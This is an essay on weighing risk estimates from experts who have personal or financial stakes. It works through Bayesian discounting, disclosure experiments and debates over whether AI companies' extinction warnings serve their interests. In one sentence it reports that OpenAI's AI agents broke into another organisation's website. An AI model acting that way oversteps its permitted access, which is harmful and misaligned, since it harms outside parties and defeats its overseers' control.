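# How much weight to give risk estimates from experts with a personal or employment stake

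## What an expert's stake is and why it bears on belief

People who have to judge a risk usually depend on experts, and the experts who know most about a hazard often work for, own part of or campaign against whatever produces it. These experts have a stake in the answer, meaning that what other people believe about the risk may help or harm their pay, shares, job, research funding, reputation or cause. Philosophers who study testimony, economists who study advice and medical researchers who study conflicts of interest have all asked how much the word of an expert with a stake should change a listener's beliefs. The question comes up over drugs, dams and chemical plants, and more recently over advanced AI.

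Suppose a town has to decide whether a chemical company may keep a large ammonia tank near a school. An engineer at the company puts the chance of a serious leak in the next ten years at 1 in 1,000. An academic who studies such tanks and has no tie to the company puts it at 1 in 50, which is twenty times higher. The engineer has inspected the welds and read the maintenance logs, which the academic has never seen. She would also lose her job if the tank closed. A resident who can't inspect any of this must decide how much weight to give each estimate.

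### Treating an estimate as evidence

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) defines an expert as someone with a large fund of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* sets out two other conceptions. On the status conception, an expert is anyone the public treats as an authority. On the reliability conception, an expert is someone whose public statements have a record of being right. Status is easy to see but doesn't guarantee that the person deserves trust. Reliability more or less does, but a layperson can't check the record without some independent way of knowing the answers. The reliability conception also hides the problem of stakes, because anyone whose salary led her to mislead the public often enough would stop counting as an expert. Goldman's definition is more useful here because it allows for an engineer who knows a great deal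 about tanks but is wrong, or misleading, about a particular one.

Some early writers on deference, John Hardwig among them, described the layperson who trusts an expert as believing without evidence. Worsnip thinks that this relies on too narrow an idea of evidence: when a reliable person asserts something, the assertion is itself evidence for it. How strong it is depends on a comparison. How probable is it that the engineer would say this if it were true, and how probable if it were false? Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio, and the ratio multiplies the odds:

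odds after hearing the report = odds before × likelihood ratio

We can simplify the arithmetic by treating the two estimates as yes-or-no answers to whether the tank is safe, meaning that the chance of a serious leak is below 1 in 200. The engineer's estimate amounts to a yes and the academic's to a no. The resident might start with a credence of 0.5 that the tank is safe, which is odds of 1 to 1 (a credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 1). If an engineer with no stake would say yes about 90% of the time when the tank is safe and 10% of the time when it is not, a yes from that engineer has a likelihood ratio of 9. It raises the odds to 9 to 1 and the resident's credence to 0.9.

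An engineer whose job depends on the tank might still say yes 90% of the time when the tank is safe, but also say yes 60% of the time when it is unsafe. The ratio then falls to 1.5, and the same answer about the same tank leaves the resident at 0.6 instead of 0.9. This drop is a discount, a reduction in how far an estimate moves the listener because of the speaker's stake.

The academic knows less about this particular tank. Suppose such an academic would say no about 75% of unsafe tanks and 25% of safe ones, so that a no counts 3 to 1 against safety. If the two experts reached their views separately, the resident can multiply their ratios. The resulting odds are 3 to 1 for safety if the engineer is disinterested and 2 to 1 against if the engineer has a stake. In this example, the engineer's stake alone determines which way the resident leans. The percentages are invented, and most of the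 difficulty lies in finding defensible ones.

### Three ways a stake distorts an estimate

The crudest way a stake can distort an estimate is deliberate shading. An engineer believes the chance of a leak is 1 in 100 and says 1 in 1,000. She can do this without lying, by running four leak models and reporting only the lowest estimate. In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Guerrero discusses situations where an expert's interests don't fully match the listener's and both know that the expert knows more. A salesperson wants a sale, a scientist wants a grant, and a doctor wants the patient to accept that a bad outcome was just bad luck. Guerrero points out that a speaker can sometimes manipulate a listener using only well-chosen true statements.

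An expert engaged in motivated reasoning sincerely reaches the conclusion she has reason to want. For example, an engineer might check an alarming sensor reading twice but a reassuring one only once, or ask for more data when the model predicts a leak but not when it doesn't. Each step would look like ordinary diligence to her and her colleagues. Goldman recognizes this possibility when he writes that interests can make experts' opinions less accurate "even if sincere". Training may not prevent such bias. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues from empirical work that experts are subject to much the same cognitive biases as novices. His claim is about cognitive bias in general, so it removes one reason to think experts are immune but doesn't show that pay in particular sways them.

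Selection effects are harder to see because they can occur even when every expert judges honestly. Suppose five engineers at the company study the tank and honestly estimate the risk at 1 in 30, 1 in 100, 1 in 200, 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,000. The company might send the fifth engineer to the public meeting. Or it might choose a speaker without regard to their estimate, but after the two most worried engineers have left for other jobs. Either way, the town hears an honest estimate from an unrepresentative engineer. Selection can also distort published findings. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, mentions the file-drawer effect: researchers struggle to publish studies that find no effect, so anyone who pools the published studies tends to overestimate the effect.

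An outsider often cannot tell which of these has happened. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison by Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Perhaps the company-funded authors softened what they wrote, or interpreted ambiguous results favourably. Or companies may mostly have paid for trials of drugs they already had good reason to expect would work, in which case the individual reports might be accurate.

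An expert's honesty rules out only some of the ways a stake can affect her estimate. Guerrero quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who holds that a layperson must prefer the expert's judgement to his own "just so long as I have good ground to trust her sincerity". Guerrero worries that we often lack such ground. But even a resident who is certain of the engineer's sincerity knows only that she says what she believes. He can rule out deliberate shading, but not motivated reasoning, which distorts the belief as she forms it, or selection, which affects who gets to speak. A neighbour who has known the engineer for twenty years and would swear that she never lies therefore has a good reason to go somewhat above 0.6, but not all the way back to 0.9.

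### The objection that this is an ad hominem

Anyone who discounts the engineer's figure because of her stake can be accused of a fallacy. The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin. The circumstantial ad hominem is dismissing an argument because of the arguer's circumstances, such as who pays her. Yap, in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, describes the ad hominem fallacy as an irrelevant personal attack made instead of a reply to the argument. The philosopher Aberdein notes that the standard account goes further and treats any appraisal of an argument based on its author as fallacious. The objection is partly right, since the engineer's salary has no effect on the welds.

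The reply depends on the difference between an argument and testimony. A reader who can check an argument's premises and whether the conclusion follows from them doesn't need to trust the person making it, so if the engineer proves a theorem, her employer is irrelevant. When she says only "1 in 1,000", she is giving testimony, and the reader has nothing but her word that the number is right for the tank. Anything that affects her reliability therefore affects how strong the number is as evidence. The stake entered the arithmetic above through the 60%, which is a fact about her and what she would say.

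Most real estimates mix claims that readers can check with claims they must take on trust. An engineer may publish a calculation that anyone with a spreadsheet can repeat, but feed it a wall thickness that only she has measured. Goldman calls claims like the wall thickness esoteric, because a layperson has no means of his own to find out whether they are true. The layperson is also badly placed to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, and won't know what objections an expert would raise. So the engineer's stake bears on the wall thickness and on whether she left out a corrosion problem, but not on the multiplication. The textbook chapter *The Social Epistemology of Argument* draws the same line, allowing personal features to count when we depend on a speaker's word to decide whether to accept her premises. Bondy (2015), in *Virtues, Evidence, and Ad Hominem Arguments*,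 adds that defending this requires no special theory of the arguer's character. If arguments should be judged on the evidence, then evidence about the source should sometimes be considered too.

A reader can still commit the fallacy by dismissing a calculation he could have checked, or by going from "she is paid to call the tank safe" to "the tank is unsafe". The likelihood ratio doesn't support that inference. If the engineer would say yes whatever the state of the tank, the ratio is 1 and the resident stays at 0.5, where he was before she spoke. Her yes should push him below 0.5 only if she were more likely to say it about an unsafe tank than a safe one, which would be strange. Yap also argues that biases, especially unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. That is some reason to check whatever can be checked before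 looking up who employs the author.

### Whether laypeople can choose between experts

A stake is one clue among several. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust more:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals of the two by people who can judge expertise, including formal credentials;
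4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

The resident can learn something from the arguments even without following them. If the academic answers every point the engineer makes and the engineer answers none of the academic's, that is some evidence that the academic knows more, though Goldman warns that a polished debater can give the same impression. The resident can also judge experts by how often they have been right, because some claims that only experts can assess today will be easy for anyone to check later. Few people now could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day could look up and see.

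Agreement is trickier than it looks, and Goldman uses the likelihood ratio to show why. Suppose a second engineer also calls the tank safe. The ratio for both reports together is the ratio for the first engineer multiplied by a new factor:

P(second says safe, given that the first does and the tank is safe) ÷ P(second says safe, given that the first does and the tank is unsafe)

If the second engineer is just as likely to go along with the first whether the tank is safe or not, the factor is 1 and her agreement adds nothing. This is true even if she goes along only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same in both cases. Ten engineers from one company may therefore carry little more weight than one. Goldman thinks a bias running through a whole discipline or research group matters more than any individual's financial interest, partly because a layperson will find it so hard to detect.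 For example, researchers competing for funds may habitually overstate to outsiders how strong their evidence is.

Goldman claims that if a layperson has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about her rival, and nothing else to go on, the layperson may put more trust in the rival. He adds that an expert's interests are often among the easier things for a layperson to find out.

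Levy doubts that Goldman's criteria do what Goldman wants. He grants that they are sensible and that people use them, but he argues that using them well takes expertise. Judging experts' interests is one example. Critics of climate-change sceptics point to the money behind them, and the sceptics say the same of climate scientists. Levy allows that the cases aren't equal, but many scientists depend on grants for part of their salary, and scientists want prestige. The usual reply is that anyone who overturned the consensus would be richly rewarded. Levy answers that gathering the evidence to overturn it would take years of work and the cooperation of many laboratories, and that financial and social pressure could make such a programme very hard to start. A layperson who is seriously unsure whom to trust can't establish which side's incentives have distorted its views more. Philosophers call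 an expert who passes judgement on questions outside her own field an epistemic trespasser, and Levy thinks a layperson who adjudicates between experts is doing much the same with even less knowledge.

This seems right about long public disputes in which both camps have something to lose, but less convincing about the ammonia tank. The resident only needs to know who employs the engineer, which is printed on the engineer's business card, rather than compare the incentives of two research communities. Levy's argument does bring out how much easier it is to know that a stake exists than to know how far it distorts an estimate. He would say that a layperson shouldn't make up numbers like the 60% in the example.

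Goldman's rule doesn't settle the tank case either, because it applies only when the layperson has nothing else to go on. Here, he knows that the engineer is the one who has seen the welds.

### Experts who know more and want something

People who know a subject well often have a stake in it too. Guerrero (2021), in *The Interested Expert Problem and the Epistemology of Juries*, describes interested experts as members of groups that meet three conditions. Members are unusually good at answering some set of questions. They are also likely to have preferences or values on the topic that differ from those of the wider community. And it is at least debatable whether morality or reason requires everyone else to share those values. One of his invented examples is Ginny Morgan, a biochemist at a company that develops genetically modified organisms. After some time in the job, she starts campaigning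 for rules that would permit them because she believes they are vital to reducing world hunger.

Guerrero asks how people come to have both expertise and a stake in a subject. Some study it because they already care about it. For others, a single experience, such as growing up amid drugs and gangs, produces both the knowledge and the concern. Morgan learned about her subject before she became an advocate. If what she learned made her one, her advocacy is partly a product of the evidence, and a reader who trusts her less for being an advocate also discounts that evidence. This argument doesn't cover her salary, and Guerrero accepts that people can deceive themselves about their motives, taking up a cause for what feel like generous reasons when it also suits their finances.

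Guerrero separates narrow interests, in the wealth or health of oneself and one's close friends and family, from broad ones, in what is good for other people, animals or the world. He applies this distinction to American juries, where lawyers can have potential jurors removed. He would keep the rule that removes people with narrow interests in a case and abolish the challenges that lawyers use against people with broad ones. In an example he borrows from the legal theorist Lon Fuller, a sailor stands trial for threatening to stick a knife in another sailor's guts. Jurors who know nothing of waterfront talk may take the words literally, while someone who had spent years on the docks might hear ordinary abuse. A lawyer could well remove that person for being too close to the case, and the jury would then understand less. Guerrero argues that people with no experience of a subject have their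 own blind spots, which courts tend to mistake for neutrality. He acknowledges that whether broad interests make jurors less accurate is an empirical question, and he has no data on it.

The engineer's interest in her job is narrow, so on Guerrero's rule she couldn't sit on a jury deciding the tank's future. But a court can replace a juror, while the town has nobody else who has read the maintenance logs. Even Guerrero, who defends interested experts as jurors, thinks a court should usually hear from them as witnesses instead when it can, because it can then examine their credentials and every juror hears what they say. The resident's position is closer to that of a court hearing a witness. He can listen to the engineer, ask about the logs, and discount what he has to take on trust.

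Guerrero writes that the problem is most acute when everyone with the relevant expertise has a stake and their stakes all favor the same conclusion. A reader who insists on a disinterested expert will then learn nothing from any expert. With the figures used earlier, a resident who ignores the engineer stays at 0.5, while one who gives her estimate reduced weight moves to 0.6. That gain is small, but on some questions it may be the only one available.

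## Finding the stake and the direction in which it pushes

The resident in the tank example can read the engineer's employer off her business card, but he needs a fuller list of what she stands to gain or lose before he can say which way her estimate is likely to be off. Her job gives her a reason to estimate the risk low. But if she calls the tank safe and it leaks, she may lose her licence and will have to face the parents of the children at the school, which gives her a reason to estimate it high.

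### Four questions about each stake

He can make the list by asking four questions:

1. What could the expert gain or lose, depending on which answer people believe?
2. Does each item reward a higher estimate of the risk or a lower one? This is the sign of the stake.
3. How large is the item next to her income, or next to her standing among people whose opinion she cares about?
4. What would happen to her if she said the opposite?

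The size of a stake depends on the person. A $5,000 consulting fee matters little to a senior surgeon but is several months' rent to a doctoral student. Asking what would happen if the expert said the opposite is a check on the other questions, because it reveals penalties that no contract mentions. If the engineer announced that the chance of a leak was 1 in 50, her manager might not sack her, but colleagues whose jobs also depend on the tank might stop speaking to her. If the academic moved from 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,000, probably nothing would happen, unless the academic had spent a career warning about ammonia, in which case the resident has found a second stake.

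The direction in which a stake pushes an estimate depends on which risk the expert is estimating. The head of an AI company may gain if people believe that future AI could be powerful enough to threaten humanity, but lose if they believe that the company's current model helps criminals. A reader who assumes that working for an AI company always pushes estimates in the same direction will get one of these wrong.

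An expert may have one stake that pushes an estimate up and another that pushes it down. These cancel only if they are about equally strong. Otherwise the estimate is biased in the direction of the stronger stake, and the reader often can't tell which one that is. The reader is then uncertain about the direction of the bias and can't conclude that the expert is neutral.

### Who has what at stake in AI

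The table applies these questions to one claim, that advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction.

| Role | Reasons to estimate high | Reasons to estimate low | Usually the largest stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI company | Makes the product look powerful; may bring rules that rivals can't afford | May frighten customers, investors and regulators | Shares and control of the company, sign disputed |
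| Employee with shares | Makes the work feel momentous; keeps safety teams in business | A halt to development would cut the value of the shares | Shares, towards low |
| Academic without company money | Journals and funders reward finding problems | Extinction may draw attention away from the academic's own subject | Standing in the field, sign varies |
| Academic with company money | Some companies fund research on extinction | The sponsor may dislike the answer | The grant or contract, usually towards low |
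| Employee of a safety organisation | Donors pay because they think the risk is high | Companies may withdraw cooperation from an alarmist | The job, towards high |
| Critic known for scepticism | A public change of mind attracts attention | Past books and talks would look foolish | Reputation, towards low |

Take an invented employee with a salary of $300,000 and shares worth $3 million. Ten years' pay depends on what happens to the company, so if she expects a high estimate to lead governments to stop the training of new models, she has a strong reason to prefer a low one. If she works on the company's safety team, though, her job exists because her employer takes the risk seriously. (Some employees have warned the public or resigned anyway.)

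In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026), the philosopher Victor Kumar argues that academics often have a stake in AI even when they take no company money. He repeats the psychologist Paul Bloom's suggestion that asking academics about AI is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. Kumar argues that journals are far more likely to publish an article about AI if it criticises the technology, and that philosophers win grants largely by identifying ethical problems that need more research. Chatbots have also forced academics to redesign their courses, and may make the skills behind their social status less valuable.

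These stakes are plausible, but they reward criticism of AI in general rather than high estimates of extinction risk specifically. A philosopher who has spent ten years on algorithmic bias may lose readers and funding if people start worrying about extinction instead. Company money doesn't always push estimates in the same direction either. Kumar points out that AI companies fund research on existential risk from AI, perhaps because it supports the impression that their technology is enormously powerful.

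Someone at a safety organisation who concluded that the risk was negligible would be arguing against the need for her own job. How much that matters depends on when she joined. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of two of the field's main organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, at about $1 million each, so few people can have chosen the subject for the money then. The stake also pushes estimates up only to a point, because a donor who thinks that catastrophe is certain has little reason to pay for preventing it. The estimate most likely to attract funding is a high risk that the organisation can reduce.

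### Whether the view came before the stake

A stake can't have produced an opinion that someone held before the stake existed or was in prospect, so comparing dates is an easy test. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published his opinion before the organisation was announced. In February 2015, in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In the second part, he wanted the United States and every other government to regulate it, and proposed that companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do. *Should AI Be Open?*, a Slate Star Codex blog post from 17 December 2015, describes OpenAI as just announced, with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs.

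The gap of about ten months means that Altman's position at OpenAI didn't give him the view, but it doesn't rule out the influence of a position he already expected. He was then running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and by June he had recently put money into a company doing AI safety research, as Galef (2015) reported in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*. His February proposals included generous funding for groups that obeyed the new rules, especially groups doing safety research. Altman less clearly passes a stricter test that asks when the person could first have expected to gain.

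Still, the evidence that Altman was being calculating is weak. He also wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably decades away, which would be an odd claim to make if he was trying to attract investors. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in The Obsolete Newsletter (2024), guesses that Altman believed what he wrote, partly because Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Altman recommends in the post, had come out the year before.

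Passing the timing test shows only that the stake didn't produce the view. A stake acquired later can still keep someone from changing his mind, or change what he is willing to say. Lovely traces Altman's statements as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 Altman said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct", and in a September 2024 essay the only downside he named was disruption to jobs. By the timing test, these reassurances deserve more suspicion than his 2015 warning, because he had a company to run when he made them. Lovely allows that Altman may simply have learned something in between. A reader who commented on the article suggested more harshly that Altman exaggerated the risk to win support for OpenAI, then minimized it when safety became expensive. That could be true, but if he benefits from both warning and reassuring, the explanation will fit almost anything he says. To test it,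 one would have to say beforehand what a sincere Altman would have done differently.

There is also a selection effect, which remains even when experts formed their views before they had a stake. People who already think AI will transform the world are more likely to found AI companies, so founders are an unrepresentative sample of everyone who has thought about the question, even if their views are honest.

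### Do extinction warnings serve AI companies?

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which said in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Companies don't usually say that their own products might cause human extinction, so critics looked for a motive.

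Some think that making AI seem dangerous helps companies advertise it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) discusses system cards, the documents that AI companies voluntarily publish to describe a model's training and failures. The card for OpenAI's GPT-4 recounts an alarming episode but leaves out the prompts and interventions of the people involved, so the model seems to have done more by itself than it did. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who sees a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode described news reports that Anthropic had called for a pause in AI development as "a lot of free marketing".

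Others think the companies want regulation that only they can afford. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, has said that some large firms spread fear of extinction because they don't want to compete with open-source AI. In CMSWire's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, makes the milder claim that people who warn of doom may be helping big companies without meaning to.

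A third account is that the companies want less regulation and talk about future catastrophe to distract officials from present harm. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, points out that US and European government documents from 2016 and 2021 never listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI. By September 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, the President of the European Commission was repeating the language of the extinction statement and praising voluntary rules. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. This sequence gives the account some support, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also appeared by September 2023, and they could have changed what officials worried about without any strategy by the companies.

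The critics differ politically. Lovely traces the argument's popularity to the left and notes that the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance later took up versions of it. Bender is concerned about labour exploitation and environmental damage, and Ng about open-source developers. Agreement among people with such different aims would normally be some evidence for their view, but they have stakes as well. Tan's firm invests in the start-ups that would have to comply with costly rules. Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, which reports on the present effects of automated decisions, a subject that competes with extinction for officials' attention.

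Each account implies things that sincere concern doesn't. If fear is good marketing for AI, the people with the most AI to sell should be among the loudest in warning about its dangers. Lovely reviewed what the heads of the largest technology companies had said by late 2024 and found that only Musk had stated outright that AI could end humanity. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia had grown in value from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years by selling the chips that AI runs on, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Zuckerberg thought the warnings were bad for business. Lovely retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, in which Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he feared that lawmakers would come to see companies like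 Facebook as harmful.

This is good evidence against a general rule that fear is profitable in the industry. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, which had to attract investors and researchers before they had much to sell. Lovely himself thinks OpenAI has gained the most from hype about the risk.

If the companies wanted burdensome regulation, we would expect them to lobby for it. Google, OpenAI and Meta instead fought California's Senate Bill 1047, which Lovely calls the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. A defender of the theory could answer that the companies would prefer a different law, but should then be able to name it. This opposition is what Kayser-Bril's account predicts. So the accusation that companies use fear to bring regulation in and the accusation that they use it to keep regulation out can't both explain the fight over this bill,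 though people often make them together.

If companies follow their self-interest, we should also expect them to avoid any request that would lose them their lead. The technology journalist Natasha Lomas, quoted in Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), pointed out that the 2023 statement didn't ask for a pause, which might have frozen OpenAI's advantage. Kayser-Bril adds that none of the executives who had called for a moratorium that March kept to it. More recent behaviour fits this expectation less well. By September 2026, OpenAI said it had slowed some development and paused some internal training over safety concerns, and Anthropic wanted a lawful way for the industry to pace its releases together (Ghaffary, *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, Bloomberg, 2026). A joint slowdown would hold back rivals too, so a leading company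 would lose less from it than from stopping alone. OpenAI probably did lose something by pausing, although it was also under pressure after its AI agents had broken into another organisation's website.

The best reply to the critics is that the worry is older than the companies. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the public-relations theory is "demonstrably false", because people in his field had held these concerns for decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He also grants in the OpenParliament transcript that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. An employee at one of the companies told Lovely that in private the founders' concern was usually genuine. That employee has a stake too, but anyone can check how old the worry is.

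Kayser-Bril's comparison with other industries seems to help his opponents, or at least not to help him. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, and the nuclear industry always played down the chance or the scale of an accident. He concludes that AI companies have invented a new strategy. But if makers of dangerous products nearly always minimise the danger, we have some reason to suspect a motive other than profit when one of them doesn't.

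On balance, marketing seems to explain fairly well how companies sometimes present their models, but it doesn't seem to explain well where the belief in extinction risk came from. A company's stories about what its model did will probably make the model sound more impressive than it is, and its assurances about the product on sale will probably overstate the product's safety. It remains uncertain whether the stake held by the head of a young AI company pushes their estimate of extinction risk up or down.

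### Requiring experts to disclose

All of this assumes that readers can find out what the stakes are. In July 2026 the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender were gathering signatures for an open letter calling on every philosophy journal to make authors disclose ties that could reasonably appear to bear on their research. UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) quotes O'Connor as saying that philosophy and industry had become much more closely connected in the previous five years. According to Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest*, the ties to be disclosed include jobs, consulting, grants and investments, as well as unpaid ties such as former affiliations, free access to a company's data or models, and close personal relationships with its employees.

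O'Connor and Callender's *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* is mainly concerned with selection, through which a business can skew a field without corrupting anyone. A soda company can pay for honest research on exercise, and a social media company for honest research on how users spread misinformation. Each paper may be sound while the literature as a whole draws attention away from the product. About 170 people had signed when O'Connor and Callender published the piece.

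Several philosophers with company ties had no objection to disclosure itself. Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, worried more about what might follow, since some medical journals had gone from disclosure to refusing papers with tobacco funding. Callender answered that he and O'Connor were asking only for transparency, though he thinks cutting ties is sometimes right, as with tobacco. Patrick Lin asked how much people would have to disclose, and whether a paid trip to a conference would count. If the purpose is to reveal possible motivated reasoning, he asked, why not include religion and voting record? O'Connor replied that industry differs from ordinary commitments because it often enters academic life to protect a dangerous product. Lin thought one could say much the same of some churches and political parties.

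Kumar also supports disclosure. He says that he has taken no money from AI companies and that a grant from a research consortium and the John Templeton Foundation paid for his essay. He objects to making authors disclose personal relationships or amend old papers, and he thinks retraction is too harsh a penalty for an omission. His larger complaint is that the emphasis on company money is misplaced. Most philosophical work on AI is already critical, he says, so a few enthusiasts with company money barely bias it, while foundations with political aims influence research far more. Callender answers that a biased minority can do great damage. Public and non-profit money paid for most of the research linking tobacco to cancer, and a handful of climate sceptics had a huge effect on public debate.

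Kumar is right that a form listing only company ties leaves out half of the stakes. That doesn't make the form misleading, because readers can already guess at stakes that a whole profession shares. They need to be told that a particular author has a contract with a particular company.

### What disclosure does to advisers and their audience

If the form works, readers learn of the stake. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether that helps them. Some of the 147 students in the experiment were estimators, who guessed how much money was in each of six jars of coins and earned more the closer they came. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Other students were advisers, who examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and sent an estimator a suggested value.

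In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one of those two a note in large type under the advice told the estimator so. The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the results in full:

| Average | No conflict | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
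|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved further from the advice, but the change was not statistically significant and didn't make up for the worse advice, so their errors grew. They also earned less and their advisers earned more, although both differences fell just short of statistical significance.

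Advisers without a conflict tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, and the average guess under disclosure almost exactly matched the true average. But individual guesses were more scattered under disclosure, so the errors were still larger. When the experimenters recalculated the errors using the unconflicted advisers' private estimates in place of the true values, disclosure still increased the errors. They then ran a version with 261 people and the sale prices of four houses, which participants could judge better. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500 on average. Those with a conflict suggested about $236,000 when it was secret and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less with disclosure than without.

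One reason disclosing a stake can make advice worse may be strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser gives a higher number because he expects the listener to mark it down. Another possible reason is moral licensing, in which misleading the listener feels fairer to the adviser once the listener has been warned. In later experiments, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, though a smaller group held back. Participants also judged misleading advice less unethical when it followed a disclosure.

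Disclosing a stake can even make people more likely to follow advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a game in which participants chose between two dice, one of which offered prizes worth more than twice as much on average. Some advisers gained only if the participant picked the worse die. When these advisers recommended it, 52% of participants complied if the adviser kept quiet about the interest and 81% if the adviser disclosed it, although disclosure made participants trust the advice less. Participants didn't want to seem to be accusing the adviser of corruption, or to refuse an openly stated wish. The effect shrank when they learned of the interest secretly from someone else or could choose in private. Someone reading a journal article alone also decides in private, so readers of philosophy journals should feel less of this pressure than patients in a doctor's surgery.

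Other researchers have found that disclosure helps, at least when listeners get feedback or can punish bad advisers. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues in response that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. The advisers knew the true value lay within a narrow range, and some gave answers outside it. Real experts usually face questions with several defensible answers, and may believe the convenient one. Estimates of extinction risk are an extreme case, since nobody will get feedback on them in time to learn whom to trust.

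Even a listener who fully accepts a warning may be unable to act on it. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some were told that the figure came from a person trying to push their answer up or down, but this made no detectable difference to how much the figure shifted their answers.

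In one of the later studies, a second adviser did help. People who received only a single piece of conflicted advice mostly accepted it, whether or not the conflict was disclosed, but they gave it less weight when they also heard from an adviser with no conflict. This seemed to work only when they received both pieces of advice at the same time, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. The town would therefore do better to publish the engineer's 1 in 1,000 and the academic's 1 in 50 on the same page, with each expert's employer beside the number, than to publish the engineer's figure alone with a warning.

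## Calculating how far an interested estimate should move you

Once the resident knows that the engineer's job pushes her towards calling the tank safe, he still has to decide how far her answer should move him. The figures of 90% and 60% for an engineer with a stake were invented. A simple model of how a stake affects a report can replace them with a single quantity, though he still has to estimate it.

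### A yes-or-no report that suits the stake

Suppose there is a probability b that the engineer's stake determines her answer, so that she would say "it is safe" whatever the tank's condition. Otherwise, she answers as an unbiased expert would and is right 80% of the time.

She may call a safe tank safe because her stake fixed the answer, or because it didn't and she judged correctly. She may call an unsafe tank safe because her stake fixed the answer, or because it didn't and she made an honest mistake. The likelihood ratio of her report is therefore:

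(b + 0.8(1 − b)) ÷ (b + 0.2(1 − b))

If the engineer's stake never fixes her answer, b is 0 and the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. If it fixes her answer half the time, as in the invented percentages, b is 0.5 and the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5.

If the resident starts with a 10% credence that the tank is dangerous, his odds are 9 to 1 in favour of safety. A "safe" verdict from an unbiased expert raises those odds to 36 to 1, which lowers his credence in danger to 2.7%. If b is 0.5, the odds rise only to 13.5 to 1 and his credence in danger falls to 6.9%.

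| Chance b that the stake fixes the report | Likelihood ratio of "safe" | Credence in danger, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.7% |
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 8.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% |

As before, a discounted report gives no support to the opposite claim, so no row of the table goes above 10%. The resident could be right to leave the meeting at 15% only if he learned something else there, for instance that she wouldn't answer a question about corrosion. (The table covers only reports that suit the stake, and an unwelcome report doesn't lose its force in the same way.)

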